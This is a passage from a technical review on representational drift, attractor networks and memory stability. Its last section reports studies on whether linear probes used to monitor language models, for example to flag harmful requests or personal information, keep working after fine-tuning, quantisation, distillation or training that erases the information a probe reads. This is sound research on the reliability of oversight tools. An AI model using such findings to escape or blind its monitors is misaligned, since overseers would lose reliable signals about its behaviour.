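This is the null-space argument from the introduction, applied to a network that feeds its own readout back into its activity.

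### Independent and correlated changes

Suppose that a readout averages N neurons with equal weights, and that each neuron's contribution changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. If the changes in every pair of neurons have a correlation of c, the standard deviation of the average is

√((1 − c)/N + c).

| Number of neurons | Error with independent changes | Error with a correlation of 0.01 |
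|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

A correlation of c = 0.01 between two neurons would be hard to detect, but it stops the error from falling below 0.1. Adding neurons beyond about 1/c, here 100, helps very little.

With unequal weights, the relevant correlation is between the products n_i Δm_i. In the four-neuron example, a change shared by all neurons did no harm because the encoding weights added up to zero. The encoding weights also averaged about zero in the networks that Dinc and colleagues trained, so a shared shift would largely cancel. But a shared loss of tuning would not cancel, because the encoding, embedding and input weights were strongly correlated across neurons, with coefficients of 0.87 to 0.97. If every neuron lost a tenth of its embedding weight, the changes would point mostly along the encoding weights, and adding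 neurons would not average them out.

### Simulated drift in small and large networks

Dinc and colleagues tested the theorem on flip-flop tasks, in which a network receives occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on several channels and has to remember the latest pulse on each. With two channels there are four possible memories, and the network holds each in its own stable state. They trained networks of 100 neurons, but training very large networks was impractical, so they drew the weights of those at random from a distribution modelled on the trained weights.

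They added drift with a standard deviation between 0.001 and 10. The largest embedding weights had a magnitude of about 1, so a drift of 1 changed the tuning of most neurons considerably. Accuracy depended on whether each latent variable still had the correct sign.

| Direction of the drift | Networks that tolerated it |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal to the encoding weights | Those with at least a few hundred neurons |
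| Fully random | Those with at least a few thousand neurons |
| Along the encoding weights | None, even with 300,000 neurons |

In one two-channel network, an orthogonal drift of 0.8 changed the tuning of single neurons far more than a drift of 0.1 along the encoding weights. The network still retained all four memories after the larger drift, but lost them all after the smaller one. A linear readout from only 100 neurons of a large network could also withstand drift, although it was a poor guide to how much drift the whole network could tolerate. Rule and colleagues found a decoder that worked for many days in parietal recordings of about 100 neurons.

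The only effect of the orthogonal drift of 0.8 on the memories was to move the stable states closer to zero. Tanh levels off as its input grows, which would explain this. A neuron with an input of 1 has an activity of 0.76. If drift raises the input of half of these neurons to 1.5 and lowers the other half's to 0.5, their activities become 0.91 and 0.46, which average 0.68. The average input is still 1, but the average activity has fallen by about a tenth, and adding neurons does not reverse this.

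This loss grows with the square of the drift, which is one reason the theorem covers only small changes. If drift keeps accumulating, a larger population can only delay the failure that Rule and colleagues expect of any fixed readout.

The simulations also keep the encoding weights fixed. Independent changes to these weights would average out in the same way, because they alter κ by (1/N) Σ Δn_i r_i. But matching changes to the encoding and embedding weights would not average out, and a real synapse has no separate encoding and embedding parts that could drift independently.

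### Slow memories need more neurons

The number of neurons a network needs also depends on how long it has to hold a variable. Dinc and colleagues built networks from neurons with a time constant of about a millisecond. A thousand neurons were enough for a latent variable that changed about as fast as the neurons, but the network needed roughly a million for one that changed over about a second.

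Averaging gives a similar figure. To hold a value for a second, the feedback has to replace what leaks away each millisecond to within about one part in 1,000. Since the error of an average falls as 1/√N, this takes about a million neurons (1,000²). The close agreement is partly luck, because the exact number depends on how widely the weights vary. But slow memories should probably also be more sensitive to drift, since an error that is harmless for a few milliseconds can build up over a second.

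### Silencing one neuron at a time

Averaging protects a variable best when no small group of neurons has much influence on it. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, measured the influence of single neurons in a task that requires a precise value. Each network had to stop an agent in a reward zone between positions 95 and 105 on a track 200 units long. On half of the trials no cue marked the zone, so the network had to work out the agent's position by adding up its speed over time. The researchers trained 162 networks, about half of them successfully, and studied one with 512 neurons most closely.

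For each neuron, they ran a trial at constant speed and zeroed the neuron's output to the other recurrent neurons, but left its connections to the output layer intact, so any effect had to come through the recurrent network. They then found where the network was most likely to stop. The neuron's displacement score is the distance between this position and the corresponding one in the undisturbed network.

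Neurons with similar activity could have very different effects on behaviour. A neuron's part in the two dominant patterns of activity, which tracked position, was a poor guide to its effect on stopping. Hawes and Nolan could shift the stopping point predictably by manipulating fewer than 2 percent of the population when they chose neurons by their effect on behaviour, but they had to manipulate more neurons when they chose them by their part in the dominant patterns. This agrees with the distinction Dinc and colleagues make between tuning and influence. They cite a cortical experiment in which disturbing neurons chosen for their effect on the network disrupted behaviour, but disturbing neurons chosen for their tuning did not.

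If influence is this uneven, the 512 neurons average out errors less well than 512 equally weighted neurons would. Suppose ten of them carried half of the weight and the other 502 shared the rest. Independent changes of equal size would then cause as much error as in an average over 39 equally weighted neurons. Hawes and Nolan do not report such weights, and silencing a neuron is a harsher change than gradual drift, so the figure for their network could be quite different.

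### Weak connections and precision

Hawes and Nolan also split the recurrent weight matrix into 512 simple components, ordered by strength. The two strongest supported the patterns that tracked position. With only the five strongest, the network earned more than 75 percent of the rewards at the speeds used in training, but it needed at least 224 to earn more than 99 percent. At half the usual speeds, a network with 128 components earned no rewards on trials without a cue.

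The weaker components correct errors. After a sudden change of speed, the full network's estimate of its position was briefly wrong, but the network corrected it at the next step. With only two components, the error remained. Removing the weaker components' input to either of the two strongest components reduced rewards on uncued trials to zero.

The size of an activity pattern was also an unreliable guide to its importance for the task. Two patterns were enough to decode position accurately, but suppressing the sixth largest, which accounted for 4.1 percent of the variation in activity, lowered performance on uncued trials by 93 percent. A probe that reads position from the dominant patterns could therefore be accurate and still miss a small displacement that ruins the behaviour.

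The two studies differ partly because their tasks require different precision. A flip-flop network is correct as long as each latent variable has the right sign, so it can tolerate a sizeable error. The agent has to estimate its position to within a few percent of the track, and small errors add up as it moves. Neither study applied gradual drift to a network that had to track a continuous quantity, so it is not known how many neurons such a network would need.

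### Plasticity confined to the dominant patterns

When averaging is not enough, the readout has to learn. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* proposes a rule, called SPLiT, that limits how much there is to learn. The recurrent weights stay fixed, and the readout adapts in two stages:

1. A version of Oja's rule follows the k patterns in which activity varies most, without knowing the correct output. It stores them in a matrix U and reduces the activity of all N neurons to k coordinates, y = Uᵀr̃, where r̃ is the activity with its average over neurons removed.
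2. A decoder D computes the output, z = Dy. The difference between this output and the correct one drives changes in D.

With 100 neurons, three patterns and one output, the error signal has to set three decoder weights instead of 100. In separate tests, confining the recurrent activity itself to a few fixed patterns made learning less sensitive to noise in the target signal, and using fewer patterns reduced that sensitivity further.

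In one test, the network learned to reach for eight targets before its readout was suddenly changed. Rotating the three coordinates among themselves barely affected later performance. Rotating the readout away from the network's activity patterns caused errors that grew with the angle. Learning stopped for 1.6 seconds after each change and resumed before scoring, so the good performance after the first kind of rotation shows that the network relearned easily, not that the rotation had no effect.

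In a further test, the patterns themselves rotated slowly. Decoding was more accurate when U followed them than when U was fixed, even though D could adapt in both cases. The analysis in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* also finds that the error stays bounded under drift, but the method assumes that the patterns change slowly enough for Oja's rule to track them.

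SPLiT also depends on a strong teaching signal. During training, the network received the correct output as feedback, and this signal was larger than the input the neurons received from one another. When the researchers froze the readout and let the network replay a 2 Hz wave using its own output as feedback, the replay was accurate for the first few cycles. The error then grew gradually, though more slowly in networks whose activity stayed within a fixed set of patterns.

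## Attractor networks: which displacements the dynamics undo

Averaging over many neurons reduces the effect of a displacement. Feedback in a recurrent network can also return the activity to where it was, without changing the weights. Each attractor has a basin, the set of starting states from which activity ends up at that attractor. A displacement that leaves the activity inside the basin is therefore temporary.

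### Point attractors and damaged cues

A simple system with two attractors has a single activity x that changes at the rate

ẋ = x − x³,

where the dot stands for change per unit of time. The activity comes to rest at 1 or −1. It can also rest at exactly 0, but any push away from 0 grows. The basin of 1 is therefore all the positive numbers. After a push from 1 to 0.3, the activity returns to 1. After a push from 1 to −0.3, it ends at −1, and if the sign of x was the memory, the memory is now wrong.

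A Hopfield network does the same with whole patterns of activity. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, describe its learning rule, which makes units that are active together excite each other and inhibit the rest. In a common version, each of N units is either 1 or −1. To store a pattern p, the rule sets the weight between units i and j to p_i p_j / N. Each unit then takes the sign of its total input, which is

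Σ_j (p_i p_j / N) s_j = p_i m,

where s_j is the current state of unit j and m is the overlap between the current state and the pattern. If a damaged cue has 20 of 100 units wrong, m is (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6. Every unit's input then has the correct sign, so the network restores the whole pattern in one step.

The rule stores multiple patterns by adding up their weights, and each extra pattern disturbs the recall of the others. With P random patterns, the disturbance to a unit's input has a standard deviation of about √((P − 1)/N). For 100 units and 5 patterns, that is 0.2 against a signal of 0.6, and about one unit in 700 takes the wrong sign in the first step. With 14 patterns, the disturbance is 0.36, and about one unit in 20 takes the wrong sign. Each basin shrinks as patterns are added, because a less damaged cue is enough to make these errors reinforce each other.

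A network of N neurons can store up to about 0.14N random patterns, according to Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences*. Beyond that limit, all the stored patterns become unstable. Similar patterns cause errors below the limit, because their attractors can merge into a spurious one that represents none of them correctly. A network that settles into this attractor removes the noise from its cue but still recalls the wrong pattern.

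Within a basin of attraction, the dynamics return displaced activity to the attractor, whereas in the flat regions of a language model's activations, a displacement can remain but have little effect on the output.

### A ring that stores an angle

Point attractors are suited to a choice between a few options. If a network has attractors only at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, it can't hold a heading of 37 degrees for long. A continuous attractor can, because every value has its own resting state. For an angle, these states form a ring. With r as the distance from the centre and θ as the angle, the simplest equations are

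ṙ = 1 − r and θ̇ = 0.

Suppose a push moves the activity outwards from r = 1 to r = 1.2. The displacement shrinks as 0.2e⁻ᵗ, so only about 0.01 is left after three time units. A displacement of 0.2 radians (11 degrees) along the ring does not shrink. The new state is as stable as the old one, and nothing in the network distinguishes it from an angle that was stored deliberately.

The network can use the ring to keep track of the current heading only because it does not undo every push along the ring. Khona and Fiete explain how an input that signals turning speed can push the activity around the ring, so that the network adds up the turns.

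Independent noise in each neuron lies mostly in directions that the dynamics correct, just as random displacements lie mostly in the null space of a readout. Khona and Fiete calculate that if N neurons hold K continuous values, only about √(K/N) of the noise's length is along the attractor, or about 3 percent for one angle and 1,000 neurons. The feedback removes the rest, but the part along the attractor accumulates. Its variance after a time T is proportional to KT/N, so a delay 100 times as long makes the typical error 10 times as large. Point attractors remove this part too, unless the noise pushes the activity out of the basin.

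These proportions assume equal noise in every direction. Mo (2026), in *Symmetry, Defects, and Diffusion in Continuous-Memory Recurrent Networks*, gives the general formula for the variance that noise adds to the decoded value,

D = ZQZᵀ,

where Q is the covariance of the noise across neurons and Z describes how strongly the decoded value depends on each neuron. On a ring of radius R with a noise variance of σ² in every direction, D is σ²/R², so doubling the radius cuts the variance to a quarter. Mo trained networks that stored two angles to keep D small, and their memory after 256 noisy steps improved in all twenty comparisons. In larger networks with four or eight angles, training for uneven noise helped when the noise was uneven, but training for even noise was better when the noise was the same in all directions.

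### When the weights change

A change in the weights can alter the dynamics themselves. Suppose it leaves the pull towards the ring intact but adds a slight flow along it:

θ̇ = −0.01 sin 4θ.

The flow is now zero at only eight angles, 45 degrees apart. It points towards the fixed points at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which are therefore stable, and away from the four in between. The continuous attractor no longer exists, and after a long enough wait the network can hold only four different values.

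Memories drift little on shorter time scales, because the flow never exceeds 0.01 radians per time unit. After five time units, no memory is off by more than 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees.

| Time since storage | Error of a memory stored at 22.5 degrees | Maximum speed × time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 degrees | 2.9 degrees |
| 25 | 12.4 degrees | 14.3 degrees |
| 100 | 22.0 degrees | 57.3 degrees |

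By 100 time units, this memory has almost reached the fixed point at 0 degrees. A memory stored just below 45 degrees moves slowly at first but eventually drifts almost 45 degrees to the same point.

The flow could instead have no fixed points. With θ̇ = 0.01, every memory moves steadily around the ring in the same direction. The early errors are as small as before, but later ones can reach 180 degrees. Mo writes both cases as θ̇ = εω(θ), where ε is the size of the change in the dynamics. Memories settle at stable angles where ω is zero, but they keep drifting around the ring if ω is never zero.

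Refitting a probe would distinguish steady drift from pinning. After 100 time units of steady drift, a frozen probe misreads every angle by one radian, but a probe refitted then reads them all correctly because the distances between the angles haven't changed. Once memories are pinned at four points, even a refitted probe can recover only the quarter of the ring in which each began.

### The fine-tuning objection

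A system is structurally stable if small changes in its equations leave the number and kind of its attractors unchanged. The system ẋ = x − x³ is structurally stable, and adding 0.01 to the right-hand side only moves its two point attractors from 1 and −1 to about 1.005 and −0.995. A system with a continuous attractor is not structurally stable, because the flow has to be exactly zero at infinitely many states, and almost any change in the weights makes it nonzero at some of them.

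*Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two neurons that inhibit each other. Each receives a constant input of 1, and its activity settles at 1 minus the other's activity. Any pair of positive activities that adds up to 1 maintains itself. At (0.3, 0.7), for instance, the neurons' net inputs are 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. These pairs form a line attractor, and the difference between the two activities can store a number.

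If the strength of the inhibition is w instead of 1, the difference d changes at the rate

ḋ = (w − 1)d.

At w = 0.99, every memory decays towards equal activity. At w = 1.01, the difference in activity between the two neurons grows until one silences the other. Ságodi and colleagues show that small random changes to all four weights leave a single stable state three times out of four. Otherwise, they leave two stable states with an unstable one between them. The probability that the line stays intact is zero.

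Synapses fluctuate, and learning changes them noisily, so no brain could keep its weights exactly right. According to the fine-tuning objection, a model that needs such precision is therefore a poor account of biological memory. Some standard models are not true continuous attractors even when their weights are undisturbed. One well-known ring network has N separate stable states when it has N neurons, and it is a true continuous attractor only with infinitely many.

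### The slow manifold that remains

Ságodi and colleagues reply that what matters for behaviour is how fast the memory moves, and that a small change in the dynamics can only make it move slowly. In all the models they examined, damage left a ring or line that still attracted activity from the surroundings, with a slow flow along it. They describe the damaged system with two equations,

ẏ = εg(y, z, ε) and ż = h(y, z, ε),

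where y is the position along the attractor, z covers all the other directions and ε is again the size of the change. At ε = 0, y does not move.

A theorem by Fenichel then guarantees that the attractor leaves behind an invariant manifold, a set of states that activity does not leave once it is there, except possibly at an edge. This manifold has the same shape as the original attractor, up to bending and stretching, and lies within a distance proportional to ε. It still attracts nearby activity, and the flow along it is also proportional to ε, so Ságodi and colleagues call it a slow manifold. If the weight change also turns ṙ = 1 − r into ṙ = 1 − r + 0.01 cos θ, for example, the ring shifts by up to 0.01 but remains a closed loop. The theorem has several conditions:

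- The original attractor must be connected and compact, which means in one piece, bounded and including its edges. A ring qualifies, but an infinite plane does not. Versions for unbounded attractors exist, though they need further assumptions.
- It must be normally hyperbolic. For a continuous attractor, this means that every direction off the attractor has a decay rate clearly above zero, while there is no decay or growth along it. In the ring, the rates are 1 and 0.
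- The equations must be smooth. Networks with ReLU units have kinks, so they need extra conditions, which the two-neuron example meets.
- The change must be small in its slopes as well as its values. Adding 0.001 sin(10,000(r − 1)) to ṙ never alters the speed by more than 0.001, but it makes the ring at r = 1 repel activity and creates new rings on either side.

Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse. If the flow along a slow manifold never exceeds a speed η, a change in the dynamics of at most η turns the manifold back into a continuous attractor. They therefore use the maximum speed to measure how far a network is from a continuous attractor. The same speed limits the memory error. Averaged over all the values that the network might store, the error after a time t satisfies

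average error ≤ t · ‖φ‖∞,

where ‖φ‖∞ is the maximum speed. This follows because no single memory can move further than its maximum speed multiplied by the time. In the ring with four stable angles, this is the last column of the table.

The reply loosens the required precision, but some tuning is still necessary. If the two neurons have a time constant of 10 milliseconds and have to hold a number for 10 seconds (1,000 time constants) with a loss of at most 10 percent, w has to be within about 0.0001 of 1. The theorem guarantees a slow manifold when the changes are small enough, but it doesn't show that the changes in a real brain are that small.

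### Direct damage and leakage

The effect of a weight change also depends on which directions it connects. Mo treats each time step as a matrix that acts on small displacements. Before the damage, a displacement along the attractor keeps its length, and one away from it shrinks to a fraction ρ of its length. Damage can change what happens along the attractor, or it can turn part of a displacement along the attractor into displacements in other directions, and back.

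Direct damage of size a changes the rate of growth or decay along the attractor by about a per step. Two leaks of sizes b and c, one off the attractor and one back onto it, change the rate by only about bc/(1 − ρ), because a displacement has to pass through both and the dynamics shrink it while it is off the attractor. With ρ = 0.5 and all damage of size 0.01, the direct damage changes the rate by 0.01 and the leaks change it by 0.0002. Leakage in only one direction does not change the rate.

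In simulations, doubling the direct damage doubled the effect, and doubling the leaks roughly quadrupled it, as the formulas predict. The protection disappears as ρ approaches 1, where the network hardly corrects displacements away from the attractor. The calculation covers only how memories converge or separate, not a steady drift that moves them all together.

### What trained networks learned

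The theorem applies to networks close to a continuous attractor but does not show whether training produces them. Ságodi and colleagues trained recurrent networks on two tasks that involve an angle. In one, the network received a turning speed and had to report the current heading throughout a 256-step trial. In the other, it had to store a target's direction for 50 to 400 steps before responding. They trained ten networks for each combination of architecture and size, and added noise to the hidden activity during training.

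To find the slow manifold, they ran each network without noise for 16 times the length of the task and kept the parts of each run where the activity moved at less than a thousandth of its highest speed. They report finding one in every solution but describe its shape in detail only for a representative set. Most were rings with alternating stable and unstable fixed points, like the damaged ring with four stable angles. In some networks the activity instead kept cycling without losing the angle. Networks that had to track two angles at once had a slow manifold shaped like a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

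Within the length of the trained task, the average error stayed below the limit set by the maximum speed. At much longer delays, it was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. In the ring with four stable angles, for instance, the average error eventually reaches 22.5 degrees, and with eight it would be half that. Two networks could do equally well at the trained length of 256 steps and very differently later, so a test at that length does not show how long a memory will last.

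The training conditions probably contributed to these results. Noise in the hidden activity favours networks that correct displacements. Ságodi and colleagues also used only linear readouts, which may have ruled out solutions based on oscillations, and they excluded networks that had not learned the task well.

Architecture affects how slow the flow is. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) studies networks in which the total activity of the population scales down each neuron's response. After these networks were trained on a similar memory task, their maximum speed along the manifold was about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴. By the error bound, each tenfold reduction in maximum speed lets a network hold a value ten times as long with the same worst-case error.

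### Large pushes and lost attractors

These guarantees all apply to small displacements. On the ring, a push of 1.3 from r = 1 through the centre carries the activity to the other side. The dynamics then restore the radius to 1 but leave the angle 180 degrees from the stored one.

It is hard to tell from a network's fixed points how large a push it can correct. Ságodi and colleagues built networks of ten neurons by specifying three points on a ring and the rates at which activity should return to them. Activity returned after pushes of size 0.01 within the plane of the ring, but it typically moved away from the ring after pushes out of the plane, even ones a thousand times smaller. The three chosen points attracted activity from every direction, but other parts of the ring did not.

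Large changes in the dynamics can remove the attractor. In another of their models, a ring exists in the limit of infinitely many neurons, and a finite network acts like a damaged version of the infinite one. In very small networks, the damage is so large that the ring disappears, leaving only a slow plane.

A gradual change can also reach a threshold, or bifurcation, where the behaviour changes in kind. Li, Chu and Wu (2024), in *Dynamics of Adaptive Continuous Attractor Neural Networks*, work this out for a network that stores a position as a bump of activity among neighbouring neurons. The neurons adapt, so those that have been active for a while receive less drive. If the bump shifts slightly, the adaptation stays behind for a moment and pushes it further. The distance s between the bump and the adaptation changes at the rate

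ṡ = (m/τ − 1/τ_v)s,

where m is the strength of adaptation, τ is the time constant of the neurons and τ_v is the longer time constant of adaptation. The bump stays put only if m is less than τ/τ_v. If adaptation is 50 times slower than the neurons, the threshold is 0.02. At 0.019 a small lag dies out, and at 0.021 it grows until the bump travels by itself. At the threshold, the decay rate of the lag is zero, so the attractor is no longer normally hyperbolic and Fenichel's theorem does not apply.

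### Correct predictions without an attractor

A network can give the right answer in a memory task without an attractor if the test ends before its activity fades. Brownell (2026) demonstrates this in *Learning Discrete Successor Transitions in Continuous Attractor Networks* with networks that represent the digits 0 to 9 as bumps of activity. After settling on a digit, the network had to move to the next one, with 0 following 9, and stay there without further input. The digits lay either on a ring or on a folded line that Brownell calls a snake.

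Both the ring and the snake networks reached 100 percent accuracy when the transition period lasted 40 steps and the score counted early activity. But Brownell found that networks often solved this version with only a brief pulse at the correct digit. He then extended the period to 120 steps, ignored the first eight steps after the transition began and scored only the late activity. The ring still reached 100 percent, but the snake reached 88 percent. The snake's errors occurred mostly where consecutive digits lay far apart on the line, especially at the step from 9 to 0.

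A network can therefore score well on prediction even if its dynamics do not hold its activity in a stable state. Brownell also calls the fading pulse the default outcome of training, but one small artificial task is weak evidence for such a general claim. He searched for suitable settings separately for the short and long tests, so the two scores are not from the same network. His stricter test checks whether activity persists, but not whether it returns after being displaced.

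### Tests that push the activity

Recordings of undisturbed activity can fail to reveal an attractor. Suppose x follows ẋ = x − x³ and stays close to 1 throughout a recording. The model ẋ = −2(x − 1) fits the recording almost perfectly, because in both, x returns to 1 at the same rate after small fluctuations. But if x is pushed to −0.5, the model predicts that it will return to 1, whereas in the real system it goes to −1.

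*Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing models of brain activity for this kind of mistake. The researchers judge a model by how well it forecasts activity, whether it has the right attractors and barriers between them, and how well it predicts responses to pushes they did not use when fitting it to the individual system. A passive recording also does not show how strongly a system responds to an input it never receives, so two systems that look identical at rest can react differently to the same push.

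García Alanis and colleagues trained two identical networks on 60 simulated systems with two attractors each, one on undisturbed activity and the other on activity with external inputs. They then adapted both to 20 new systems. With only two to five measurements of a new system, the network trained with inputs predicted the system's behaviour more accurately, including how often a push moved the system from one attractor to the other. The benefit came mostly from training on the effects of inputs, and less from training on rarely occupied states. Both networks received exact, noise-free rates of change, so these results don't show whether the method works on real recordings.

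In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026), fitted models recovered simulated point, line and two-state attractors better when the pushes were more numerous, varied in size and irregularly timed. How well a model predicted later activity was a better guide to its accuracy than how well it reconstructed the recorded activity.

Recovery from a push is not enough to establish an attractor. Khona and Fiete point out that a population may copy a signal from elsewhere, in which case its activity would be confined to a few dimensions and would recover quickly because the incoming signal overwrites the disturbance. They therefore look for the same set of states across time, across conditions and in sleep, including when no input specifies a particular state. They also suggest pushing the activity along the supposed attractor. If the population maintains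 the memory or feeds the population that does, the new value should persist after the push ends.

The expected results differ between mechanisms, provided that no input indicates the correct value during the test:

| Mechanism | Long delay | Push away from the stored states | Push towards another stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring attractor | Value stays, apart from noise | Returns to the old value | Keeps the new value |
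| Separate point attractors | Value stays if it began at an attractor | Returns, if still in the basin | Returns after a small push, switches after a large one |
| Fading pulse | Activity disappears | Fades with the rest | Fades with the rest |
| Copy of a memory held elsewhere | Value stays | Returns to the old value | Returns to the old value |

A slow manifold gives the same results as the ring attractor at short delays and resembles point attractors or a steady drift at long ones. The tests therefore need several delays as well as several sizes of push.

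A test for recovery should check the hidden activity as well as the output. *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) examines grids of simple cells that grow an image by repeatedly updating their states based on their neighbours. After a push, the activity did not return properly to its original attractor and may have settled on another. Training had constrained only the visible colours, which many different hidden states could produce.

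### Evidence from brains

The most direct evidence for point attractors comes from an area at the front of the mouse motor cortex. While mice remembered a choice between two actions for about a second, activity in this area moved towards one of two states. When researchers disturbed the activity during this delay, it either recovered or switched to the other state, and after a switch the mouse made the wrong choice. In the hippocampus, place cell activity can switch abruptly from one spatial pattern to another, which *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain* (2025) also interprets as a sign of attractors.

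Khona and Fiete consider the rodent head-direction system the strongest case for continuous attractors. Its population activity forms a ring during waking and the same ring during dream sleep, when the animal has no outside view to set the direction. When natural fluctuations move the activity off the ring, it flows back. This shows that the dynamics undo displacements off the ring, but it can't establish that the flow along the ring is exactly zero.

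Evidence from the circuit that holds the eyes in place suggests that the brain also tunes its attractors. Neurons in this circuit keep firing at graded levels that depend on eye position, even in the dark. When researchers moved the surroundings to make it seem that the eyes were slipping, the circuit's feedback gradually became stronger or weaker. Visual errors can thus adjust the feedback that maintains the memory of eye position, so the weights don't have to stay accurate on their own.

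## Language models after further training: what happens to probes

After a language model's first round of training, developers usually train it further to follow instructions, adapt it to a particular job or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Some also use probes to monitor the model, for example to flag harmful requests from the activity they produce in it. If the model changes but the probe doesn't, the probe may no longer measure the same property.

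After an update, no feedback returns the activity to its old pattern, as it would in an attractor network. The effect on a linear probe depends on the direction of the displacement. The probe's score is

s = w·h + b,

where h is the activity in the chosen layer, w is the list of probe weights and b is a constant. A displacement d changes the score by w·d. The probe therefore has a null space of its own, made up of every displacement perpendicular to w.

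### Fine-tuning and quantisation

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Evan Duan fitted probes to two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and reapplied the same probes after twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The other seven were forms of fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, using LoRA, which trains an adapter on top of the original weights without changing them. Duan trained adapters for three purposes (general instructions, refusing unsafe requests and removing personal information from text) and tested each one both as a separate add-on and merged into the original weights. The seventh fine-tuning update, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on top of a quantised model.

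The probes read the residual stream at the prompt's last token (a word or piece of a word), in six layers. For every model, property and layer, Duan fitted five probes to overlapping parts of the training data. This gave 2,520 comparisons of a probe before and after an update.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Share of probes that lost at least 0.05 | Share that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
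| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the losses came from the trained weights and not from the way the model ran.

Duan attributes the contrast to quantisation being meant to preserve the model's outputs, while fine-tuning is not. But preserving outputs can't fully explain the contrast, because an exact rotation of the residual stream also preserves them and still makes a frozen probe fail. A simpler explanation is that rounding leaves every weight close to its old value, so the activations also stay close to their old values.

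The losses also varied with the property:

| Property | Median AUROC before the update | Median change | Share that lost at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text contains personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% |
| Request is harmful | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% |
| Situation is high-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% |
| Request is unsafe, not just alarming in its wording | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% |

A third of these comparisons involve quantisation, which caused hardly any large losses. Among the fine-tuned models, the share of comparisons with large losses for personal information is therefore above 80 percent. Duan suggests that personal information may occupy directions in which activity varies little, so training displaces it easily. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also retrained how the model handles personal information. But the safety adapters did little harm to the probe in the last row,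 so training a behaviour does not always damage the probe for it.

The evidence is weaker than the number of comparisons suggests, because the five probes in each group shared most of their training data and nearly the same probes failed whether the adapters were separate or merged. The fine-tuning results rest mainly on four adapters for each of two models.

In 42 cases, Duan fitted a new probe to the updated model. The new probes recovered a median of 98 percent of the AUROC that the frozen probes had lost. For example, if the AUROC had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, a typical new probe would bring it back to about 0.948. In most of these cases, the property was still linearly readable but in a different direction.

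Duan reports only how well the probes performed, not how well the models did their own tasks before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is also meant to change what a model does, so these shifts do not qualify as representational drift.

### Information that moves and information that disappears

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a more severe failure in small language models that were still training. Probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. They were also at chance in all six tests that moved a probe between models trained from different random seeds.

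To find out whether the information had gone, Dingeto ran the same inputs through both versions of a model and fitted an affine map from the new activity to the old,

h_old ≈ A·h_new + c,

where A is a matrix and c is a constant displacement. With this map in front of it, the old probe worked as well as it had on its own model in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss.

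The two-unit network shows why a rotation may not be enough. Suppose an update rotates the activity by 90 degrees and then doubles the second unit. Input A moves from (3, 1) through (−1, 3) to (−1, 6). Its length grows from √10 to √37, and no rotation can undo this because rotations preserve length. An affine map can, by halving the second unit and then rotating the result back. In the small language models, full recovery took an affine map acting in roughly 16 to 64 directions. By contrast, continued training in the linear networks of Pashakhanloo and Koulakov mostly rotated the code.

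Other experiments by Dingeto removed information instead of moving it. In one, a second network described the model's hidden activity in words, and a third network reconstructed the activity from the description. Dingeto then trained the original model to bring its activity closer to the reconstruction, which reduces variation in everything the description leaves out. At every training strength tested, existing probes could no longer read details they had read before, and newly trained probes were less accurate too. The model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, did not change.

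The details may survive in a nonlinear form that a linear probe cannot recover, but the training method gives good reason to think they were lost. The experiment also shows that a model can lose information from a hidden layer and keep its task performance, if the task does not require that information in that layer.

In the other experiment, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a small public language model, with extra linear outputs that had to report which of 64 chosen words had occurred in the text. New probes could then detect the words with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in an ordinary version of the model. Once training continued without the extra outputs, this advantage quickly disappeared:

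| Further training steps | AUROC of new probes for the chosen words | Accuracy in naming one of the 64 words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98–0.99 | 99% |
| 250 | 0.83–0.85 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.81–0.82 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 0.79–0.81 | 17% |

Dingeto fitted new probes at every stage, so outdated probes can't explain the decline. Switching to a different collection of texts can't explain it either, because new texts from the original collection had the same effect. Using the extra outputs on every tenth step kept the AUROC at 0.85 to 0.90.

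The model probably made little use of this information, since its behaviour hardly changed when Dingeto replaced the activity that carried it. Training on text prediction alone would then do nothing to preserve it. A property that the model needs for its task should be more likely to survive, but these experiments do not test that directly.

Dingeto gives the perplexity for the first of these experiments, but the main account of the failing probes doesn't include it, so it is unclear whether those models' performance stayed the same while their representations moved. Most of the results also come from single training runs.

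### Probes that survive a rotation

A probe can still work after heavier training, as Tsatsos (2026) found in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He fitted probes to four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and applied them to two successors of each. One was the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a distilled model, which DeepSeek had made by training the base model on about 800,000 examples produced with its stronger reasoning model, R1.

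The probes classified requests in XSTest as safe or unsafe. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts in which both kinds contain alarming words. For instance, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe because it refers to a computer program. Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of prompt that were not in its training data.

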